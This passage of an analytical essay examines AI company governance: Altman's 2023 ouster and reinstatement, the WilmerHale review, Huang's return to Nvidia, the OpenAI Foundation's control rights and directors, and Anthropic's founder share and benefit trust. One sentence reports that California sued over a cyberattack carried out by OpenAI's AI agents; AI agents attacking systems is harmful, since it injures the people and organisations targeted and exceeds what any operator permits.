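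The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. OpenAI announced on November 29 that Microsoft would gain a non-voting observer on the board.

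### Altman's advantages

Altman's position as chief executive gave him better information than the directors had. They had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and with so little information they were badly placed to check a complaint about him. Much of their case came from two of his subordinates, and publishing the details would probably have exposed those two. After the firing, Murati messaged Altman about the directors' deliberations as they happened, including who would replace him. No evidence has emerged that the directors had a similar source close to Altman.

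Altman also had the staff's public support. By a common count, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed the letter, and Field puts the eventual total above 750. Many had already posted hearts on social media in support of him, along with the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Nobody knows how many would have left, because the directors gave way before anyone had to carry out the threat, which they could have tested only by risking the whole company. Altman told the staff afterwards that OpenAI "didn't lose a single employee."

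Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their shares on an exchange and depended on occasional organised sales. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead one that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and The Information reported that Altman's removal had put the sale at risk. Suppose an employee held shares worth $1 million at that price and expected them to be worth $200,000 if the company collapsed. That employee had little to lose by signing the letter and would be $800,000 better off if the company stayed together. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

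It is hard to say how much typical employees stood to lose in 2023, but Joshua Achiam, a long-serving OpenAI employee, confirmed in testimony in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). By then, the company's valuation had reached $852 billion, about ten times the 2023 figure.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more believable. Engineers can usually find other jobs, but 700 people who resigned separately would scatter among competitors. Nadella offered to hire all of them to work under Altman, so they could leave together and continue much of the same work. They would still have preferred to stay, since moving would have put their OpenAI shares at risk. The offer was therefore most useful to them as leverage, but it also gave them somewhere to go if the threat failed.

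Investors had no votes on the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI needed their money. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and Nadella openly backed Altman, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever told the court, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." OpenAI's lawyers used recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that the company's leaders had believed huge outside investment was necessary. McCauley had voted to remove Altman, so the directors who opposed him would have found it hard to ignore what investors thought. Bloomberg News reported that investors had drawn up a list of possible new directors, which was said to include Taylor.

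The directors also had no successor who would defend their decision. Murati knew the company well, and the board had praised her as "exceptionally qualified" when it appointed her interim chief executive. But according to Toner's testimony, Murati told the directors that she would not stay on unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought that Murati herself was best placed to do that and did not realize it. Two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned the job down before Shear accepted it.

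The board struggled to replace Altman mostly because it lacked willing candidates, not capable ones. In his message to staff on his return, Altman wrote that his leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". If he was right, the directors could have found someone able to manage OpenAI, but not someone the staff would follow while Altman was available.

### The WilmerHale review

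In December 2023, a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. They had taken no part in firing him, but a finding that he should have stayed fired would have cast doubt on that deal. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

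OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that they had described their reasons accurately in public. They had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

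The board took this as support for Altman. It expressed full confidence in him and Brockman, and gave Altman back his board seat. But a finding that the directors did not have to fire him does not settle whether they were right to, because a chief executive's dishonesty can justify dismissal without requiring it. Taylor told reporters that the earlier board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

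The finding on safety is also narrower than it may seem. At the trial, some of the directors' complaints concerned safety procedures, for example in the release of GPT-4 in India. These complaints can fit WilmerHale's account if the directors worried mainly about whether Altman told them the truth about such procedures, and less about the danger of a particular product.

Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI never published a full report. Its summary describes neither the individual allegations nor Altman's answers to them. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that many employees and executives had expected a written report. Altman recalled that new directors had received the details in oral briefings, but another person involved disputed this. The trial testimony has since filled some of the gaps, but both sides chose their evidence to win the case.

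### Other explanations for the reversal

The directors' own mistakes may explain why they lost. They accused Altman of a lack of candour but would not give examples, so the public and most of the staff had to guess. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the accusation, and he described the firing as "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The staff's letter objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". In a 2025 deposition summarised by Particle News, Sutskever himself said the process was rushed and the board inexperienced.

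The directors would probably have kept more support if they had prepared Microsoft and published two or three solid examples. But a better explanation would not have persuaded everyone. Murati and Sutskever had supplied much of the evidence, and they still signed the letter. The directors acted in secret partly because of Altman's advantages. They believed that he manipulated the board's processes, which gave them a reason to act before he found out. This ruled out a full inquiry and left Microsoft with little notice of the firing.

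Employees may also have sincerely thought that Altman was the best person to lead OpenAI. They had seen more of him than the independent directors, and under his leadership the company had grown from a small research laboratory into the maker of the world's best-known chatbot. A board should take that judgement seriously, but a petition signed by 97% of staff is weak evidence that they held it, because refusing looks disloyal once most colleagues have signed. Toner has also said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

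People could also sign the letter without trusting Altman. Sutskever voted to reinstate him because he feared that the company would collapse, according to Republic World. In 2026 Sutskever still defended his part in the firing. Murati signed first and later testified that Altman had not always been honest with her. Their signatures show that they preferred OpenAI with Altman to no OpenAI, and other employees could well have reasoned the same way.

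Finally, the directors may have been wrong about Altman. If so, his return corrected an error, and there is little reason to object to it. WilmerHale's finding and OpenAI's enormous growth since then give this view some support. But growth is weak evidence of candour, and the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, not its valuation. Their complaint also looks more substantial than it did in 2023, because Murati, who had no part in the vote, described similar behaviour in sworn testimony.

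Most of the staff and investors who forced the reversal did not know the directors' evidence. They may have been right about Altman in general, but they could not have weighed the specific allegations against him. The same pressure would probably have built up even if those allegations had been much worse, at least until the directors published them. This is the strongest reason to treat the episode as entrenchment, even for someone who thinks Altman deserved to stay.

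On Thursday, the directors had decided that OpenAI would serve its mission better under someone else. By Monday, they had to decide whether it would do so better under Altman or with almost no staff. As in Shleifer and Vishny's theory, a board can believe that its leader should go and still be right to keep him, because removing him would do too much damage. Some critics go further and argue that the directors defeated their own mission by trying to remove him at all.

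### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Three years later, Jensen Huang made a similar return at Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, which he had co-founded and led for 33 years. He resigned as chief executive and director on November 12, 2026, after he admitted being unfaithful to his wife and press reports alleged that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Eleven days later, Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him.

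Staff again showed their support within a day. *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026) describes the response to an internal post urging Huang's return. An open letter gathered more than 150,000 names, including Musk's. Its organisers counted over 7,500 Nvidia employees among the signatories, but nobody could verify the signatures, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). By November 20, 10,000 signatories had described themselves as employees, according to Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026). Nvidia employs tens of thousands of people, so even if all 10,000 were genuine, they were a far smaller share of the staff than at OpenAI.

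Investor pressure also recurred, this time through the stock market. Nvidia's shares opened down 12% or 14%, depending on the report, and were still down about 4% at midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). A 4% fall is about $160 billion for a company worth roughly $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026) reported that the shares rose sharply when Huang came back. Nvidia had no permanent successor ready either. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim CEO while keeping her old job, and the board had only begun its search.

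Huang lacked other advantages that Altman had. Apparently no company offered to hire all of Nvidia's staff, as Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's. Nvidia's shares trade on an exchange, so its employees were not waiting for a special sale, although they could still lose money when the price fell. Huang had resigned, so the directors did not have to defend a secret vote against him.

The US government played a role in Huang's return but not in Altman's. Nvidia's directors said input from senior officials had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. President Donald Trump later called their decision "correct and proper", according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

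Nvidia's board also came through the episode in a stronger position than OpenAI's. It announced no departures. The directors had appointed Harvey Jones as their first chair on the day Huang's resignation became public, and he kept the post. Huang is back in charge of the company, and a committee of independent directors is still investigating the alleged intelligence operation.

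## Who chooses OpenAI's directors

The nonprofit at the top of OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has no shareholders who could vote its directors in or out, because its 2015 certificate of incorporation made it a non-stock corporation. When a seat falls vacant, the remaining directors choose who fills it. The Foundation's board also appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company, whose board appoints the chief executive.

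Many charities fill their boards this way, but few of them control a large company. Fried (2026), who co-wrote *Pay without Performance*, calls people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians". A mission guardian is a person or body that investors did not choose and that can put a company's mission above investors' wishes. By Fried's count, only the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had tried such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks the guardians at Ben & Jerry's hurt both the company's investors and its mission.

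### The special voting share

The Foundation's power over the company's board comes from Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the Foundation keeps this stock, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create new shares that carry a vote for directors, except for some shares issued in acquisitions and similar deals.

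The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, which made up about 26% of the company in October 2025 and were worth roughly $130 billion. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that the Foundation could sell all of these and still control the board. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the Foundation's endowment is a single stake that is hard to sell, and the Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. It will probably have to sell some shares to pay for that.

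If the Foundation sold its shares, though, other shareholders could more easily remove the directors it appoints. Those shareholders cannot appoint directors themselves, but Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter allows a two-thirds shareholder vote to remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders hold 74% and need about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds. If the Foundation had sold everything, they would need only 67%. The Foundation would still choose the replacement for any director they removed.

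No investor can take the Class N stock from the Foundation, but the Foundation's directors can give it up. Nonprofit control therefore lasts only as long as these directors, who choose their own successors, want to keep it. They must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or to any amendment that removes their right to appoint the company's directors.

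### The power to halt a release

The Foundation can also intervene in the company's decisions without replacing anyone. Its Safety and Security Committee, made up of Foundation directors, can require the company to add safeguards or stop the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. California's terms also call for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

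Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The terms bar its chair from sitting on the company's board but let him observe all meetings of that board and its committees. He must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get on safety and security. Other members of the committee include Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, who have votes on the company's board.

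The extent of the committee's power is unclear. The document that lists its authorities, which the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024, is not public, and OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Stopping the launch of a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but a contract with the military might not. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon. The committee has made some use of its power, since the same update cites Kolter's testimony that it had twice formally requested a delay.

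### How OpenAI arrived at this structure

Until 2025, the nonprofit managed the commercial business directly. The business was a limited liability company, a legal form whose owners can largely write its rules. Its operating agreement put OpenAI's mission above any obligation to make a profit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

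Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review two months earlier. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to serve. For OpenAI, that means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also reviewing the plan.

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the nonprofit could not properly give up control. The letter pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity, not to build it. Without control over how OpenAI developed AGI, the nonprofit would lose its main means of pursuing that purpose, and a large endowment for hospitals and schools would not replace that control.

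OpenAI changed course on May 5, 2025, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to California later that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided this after "serious deliberation" and consultation with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Delaware's account emphasises the "engagement and prompting" of the attorneys general.

OpenAI may also have created Class N stock to guard against a takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid. The newspaper noted that companies commonly issue such rights to "entrench the power of founders". Class N stock can protect the mission from investors and also protect sitting directors from a hostile buyer, and OpenAI may have wanted it for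 both purposes.

The critics were not satisfied in May, because appointing a company's directors gives the nonprofit much less control than managing the company. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's appointee might therefore conclude that the law required putting profit first in a particular case. The nonprofit could dismiss that director, but the replacement would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice. The critics asked OpenAI to require in the company's charter that the mission come first in every decision.

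In October 2025, the attorneys general secured this only for safety and security decisions. The table compares the three arrangements, mostly following Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it directly | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can block actions on safety and security |
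| Control of AGI, once OpenAI develops it | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Limit on investors' profits | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus the excess profits | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The warrant gives the Foundation additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed where the public might need caution. The concern is fair because the committee that can halt a release is part of the Foundation, which would profit from fast growth.

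Directors may now consider only the mission when they decide safety issues, so its wording matters more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, though Fried thought the change was less significant than it might appear. A director who takes "benefits all of humanity" seriously would still have to care about catastrophic accidents.

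The outcome left the Foundation with far more power than the 2024 plan would have, but much less than it had before. Bonta and Jennings still have a role in enforcing the terms. When California sued over a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, it named both the Foundation and the company as defendants.

### The directors in December 2026

The Foundation has eleven directors. Nine of them also make up the board of OpenAI Group, while Kolter and Paul Christiano attend its meetings without a vote.

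| Director | Joined | Background | Role on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Chief executive of Quora; former chief technology officer of Facebook | Director |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs the AI company Sierra | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Rejoined March 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Cancer doctor; former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Director |
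| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon | Observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Founder of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | Director |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Director |
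| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of BNY; former chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs | Director |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI safety researcher; led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 | Observer |

Christiano did early research on training models with human feedback as part of his work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his work for the center. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

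Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before a deadline. Delaware's terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who did not serve on the company's board. California's terms differ slightly, calling for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. That could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. By appointing a newcomer, OpenAI met Delaware's wording without any sitting director leaving the company's board. OpenAI Report Card, a review by critics of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls this the "bare minimum".

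Coles and colleagues call directors co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. By that definition, nine of the eleven Foundation directors (82%) are co-opted. The other two are Altman himself and D'Angelo, who joined a year before Altman became chief executive in 2019. The figure is the same whether Altman's tenure is counted from 2019 or from his return in 2023. On the company's own board, seven of nine directors (78%) are co-opted. The average share in Coles and colleagues' sample of US companies was 47%.

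The score is high partly because three of the four directors who voted to remove Altman lost their seats in 2023. Almost nobody on the board predates him, but the score doesn't measure how much say he had in choosing the others.

### Did Altman choose the board?

Fortune's article on Fried's argument also states that Altman selected the current board himself. The public record supports this much better for some seats than for others.

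The best evidence comes from text messages that Altman exchanged with Microsoft's executives in November 2023. According to GeekWire, he proposed a board of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but without a seat. OpenAI ended up with that board. But Altman did not choose freely. D'Angelo had just voted to fire him, and Altman wrote that he would "accept" Summers, then asked the executives whether they could accept the arrangement too.

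Fortune (2023) reported that these three directors were to create a larger board. Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman joined in March 2024, when Altman regained his seat, so he had no vote on their appointments. He may still have had influence. Courthouse News reported that jurors in Musk's lawsuit saw texts in which Altman and Satya Nadella discussed new directors after his return.

The other six directors joined after Altman regained his vote, when he was one member of a larger board. No public document shows who proposed these directors or whether anyone objected.

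Altman is therefore known to have proposed two of his ten current fellow directors, Taylor and D'Angelo, and D'Angelo was a sitting director who had voted against him. Altman helped choose the small group that began rebuilding the board, and he has had a vote on most appointments since. This gives him considerable influence over the board that is supposed to supervise him, but the evidence does not show that he selected all of it.

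Influence over appointments matters less if directors act independently once appointed. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said in 2025 that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". Christiano fits that description less easily, because he has long taken seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. But he has no vote on the company's board, which chooses the chief executive.

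### One group of people on two boards

The nine directors who sit on both boards have a different legal duty on each. Suppose OpenAI could earn an extra $5 billion by lobbying against a law that protects the public. Lobbying probably falls outside the safety and security rule, so as directors of the company they may weigh the $5 billion against the mission. As directors of the Foundation, they owe their loyalty to the mission, and might have to ask whether they themselves should keep their seats on the company's board after approving the lobbying. Kolter and Christiano could object, but they would need four of the nine to win a vote of the full Foundation board.

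California's terms require the nine directors to take annual training on these duties. The training can clarify which interests they should consider, but it is unlikely to make a reluctant director more willing to admit a mistake.

Not For Private Gain argues that if most directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them will no longer constrain the company. That power would still protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft, which held about 27% of the company after the restructuring. An arrangement meant to protect the mission would then mostly entrench the people in charge.

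Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. According to OpenAI Report Card, Altman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the restructuring. Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner, and Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties don't show that any director put private interests first, but they make it more useful for the Foundation's board to include people who had no part in the company's decisions.

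OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and advance its mission and commercial success together. Two separate boards could disagree for months, leaving staff and investors unsure who was in charge.

A better argument for the overlap is that it keeps the Foundation's directors informed. The independent directors who voted to remove Altman had been poorly informed, and one had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A Foundation director who also sits on the company's board sees the company's plans early and can question its managers. A fully separate Foundation board would depend on reports from the people it was supervising.

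But Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, attends the company board's meetings and receives its papers without having a vote, which suggests that a director can be well informed without one. If that access is enough for him, it should be enough for most of his colleagues. A vote does let a director change a decision before the company makes it. That seems a reasonable case for having a few people on both boards, but a weaker one for having nine.

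### Does the legal form suit OpenAI?

Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, argues that OpenAI's legal form is a more basic problem than who sits on the boards. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that want to add a public purpose, so its rules protect directors who give up some profit for that purpose. OpenAI started with a mission and adopted the form to make room for profit, and the rules now protect its directors when they sacrifice some of the mission to make money.

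Delaware also lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Goldblatt thinks this shields the decisions that a company with a mission most needs to police. When a company has both a broad mission and a legitimate profit motive, courts also have no benchmark for judging how its directors balanced the two.

The October 2025 terms address part of this, since they bar directors from considering profit on safety and security issues. Goldblatt replies that formal powers like the committee's need something to trigger them, and that steady commercial pressure may never do so. If a company shortened its safety testing by 5% before each new model, for example, perhaps no single release would look bad enough to halt, but after ten models it would be testing for about 40% less time. Goldblatt also doubts that any such structure could stop a government from compelling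 a company to act, or an executive from bypassing the board.

As a test, Goldblatt compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Anthropic resisted at great commercial risk. OpenAI had the more elaborate structure for protecting its mission but did not visibly resist. Goldblatt concludes that the conviction of the companies' leaders, rather than the companies' legal structures, explains why they responded differently.

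One dispute involving two companies is limited evidence for that. Governance also partly determines which convictions a company's leaders hold, because someone has to choose the leaders. If conviction matters as much as Goldblatt thinks, the power to replace a chief executive becomes more important. At OpenAI, the board holds that power, and its last attempt to use it failed.

### The planned share listing

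In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed for a possible stock market listing. In September, Altman told Fortune that the listing would not happen in 2026 because "given everything happening with safety" it would be a bad time to go public. OpenAI has given no target date, but *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the listing could come in 2027 or later. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interprets the appointments of Vélez and Vince as a sign that the company was preparing for public investors.

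Under the present terms, buyers of OpenAI's shares will not be able to choose its directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. If they do, a listed OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, but California's terms would still require most of its directors to be independent.

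## How Anthropic divides power between its trust and its founders

At OpenAI, one nonprofit appoints every director, but Anthropic splits the task between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its seven co-founders. The trust, whose trustees own no part of the company, elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders control the vote for the other three and decide most questions that Anthropic puts to its shareholders.

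Outside investors choose neither the trustees nor the founders, so the two groups together protect Anthropic's leaders and its mission from the stock market. It is less clear how well the trust can check the founders. That depends on who can take away the trust's powers, which seems to have changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### Five classes of stock

A share in an ordinary company carries both a claim on its profits and a vote on its affairs, but Anthropic has largely separated the two. The table is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus it filed two days before trading began.

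| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other shareholders | General matters, including three directors; one vote per share, 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the co-founders (one share) | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four directors | No |
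| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |

Class N shares let Anthropic raise money from its suppliers without giving them votes. When its offering closed, Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of these shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, which has a vote, if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders keep their majority when this happens, because the remaining 49.9% of the vote is divided among more shares.

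The founder share always carries 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes grows as Class A votes are added. If the Class A shares carried 10 billion votes, the founder share would carry about 10.04 billion, and the founders would win by about 40 million votes even if every Class A holder voted against them. If Anthropic then sold enough stock to double the Class A votes to 20 billion, the founder share would grow to about 20.08 billion. According to the filing, Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote".

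The founders' financial stake is much smaller. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion between them, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund. Those figures imply that the company has about 17 billion shares and that the founders own around 10% of them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stake, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. A founder could give away as much as 98% of their stake and still have a say in how the founder share is voted.

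Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements among the exhibits to Anthropic's IPO filing that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote shares that charities own. The charities cannot revoke the agreements.

### What each group can block

The founders' 50.1% of the vote decides three board seats, and the trust fills the other four. If investors wanted to replace Amodei because he had delayed a profitable model, they would lose the vote on the three seats and have no vote on the four. The trust's directors could still dismiss him. A sale of the company would normally need approval from both the board and the shareholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could block it.

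However, dismissing Amodei would not remove him from the board. The trust can remove only the directors it elects, and he holds one of the other three seats, so he could remain a director as long as most of the founders supported him.

A chief executive dismissed by the board might also keep his part in the founders' vote. A co-founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Dismissal by the board for poor judgement does not obviously fit any of these. If he did keep his part in the vote, the directors would have to run Anthropic with a new chief executive while the old one helped direct a majority of the shareholder vote.

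### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders vote their 50.1% as a single block and decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them control all of it. The seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Chris Olah. The Amodeis therefore need the support of two other founders. This spreads power more widely than at Meta or SpaceX, where one man holds most of the votes, though all seven are colleagues who left OpenAI together in 2020.

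If no majority of the founders agrees, the founder share splits in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a resolution, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, the founder share also splits 60 to 40, and the resolution passes as it would without the founder share. The founders' own Class A shares count towards that 60%, but public investors would have real influence, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

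The founder share has no fixed end date, but it expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. According to Ya Libnan, the founders' successors also count, so the share could outlast the seven original founders.

Even then, investors would gain power slowly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, also a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. This staggered structure is one of the six provisions in Bebchuk and colleagues' entrenchment index. The trust's share never expires, so the trust would keep electing a majority. Even if a holder of that share did not care about Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have a legal duty to weigh it.

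### How the founders got their share

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until 2026. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give them extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the plan. The company arranged to issue the share carrying the extra votes immediately before its offering closed on November 20.

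The existing shareholders must have agreed to the plan, because it changed the company's charter. Their consent is fairly weak evidence that they thought founder control was good in itself, because they were about to be able to sell their stock on an exchange for the first time, and few would have wanted to delay that by fighting the founders. Members of the public who bought shares in November had no say in the plan, but they could read the terms before buying.

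### The trustees and the directors they choose

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, before the founder share existed, when it closed its Series C funding round and added Class T stock to its charter. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors with the right incentives to balance investors' interests against the public's at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

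The trust has five positions, and four people filled them in late 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was formerly a managing director at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, an economist with a Nobel Prize, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in July.
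- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. He joined in October, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

The prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such a body may be good enough at choosing sensible directors. The lack of a safety specialist would matter more if the trustees ever had to judge for themselves whether the company was underrating a danger.

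Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, so the trust selects its own members, much as the OpenAI Foundation's board does. Trustees serve one-year terms and can reappoint one another without limit. They are independent of the company in that they own none of its stock, but Anthropic said in an earlier announcement that they choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". According to Zinner, the current rules require them to give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

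Daniela Amodei, one of the leaders the trust exists to check, sits on the committee that learns in advance whom the trust plans to appoint. Anthropic can put an executive there because Nasdaq treats it as a controlled company. Advance notice could prevent an embarrassing mistake. It also gives her a chance to object while the choice is still open, though not a veto.

The trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board. This avoids the problem at the OpenAI Foundation, where nine people would have to judge decisions they had made as directors of the commercial company. But it leaves the trustees with less direct knowledge of the company. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026)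 reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If they can stop a decision, they probably do it through the directors they choose.

Before the offering, the charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust about certain plans, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then ask its directors to object.

In February 2026, the trust gained the right to elect four directors. Its appointees first filled all four seats on April 14, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis. He joined Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House; and Jay Kreps, a technology executive. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director.

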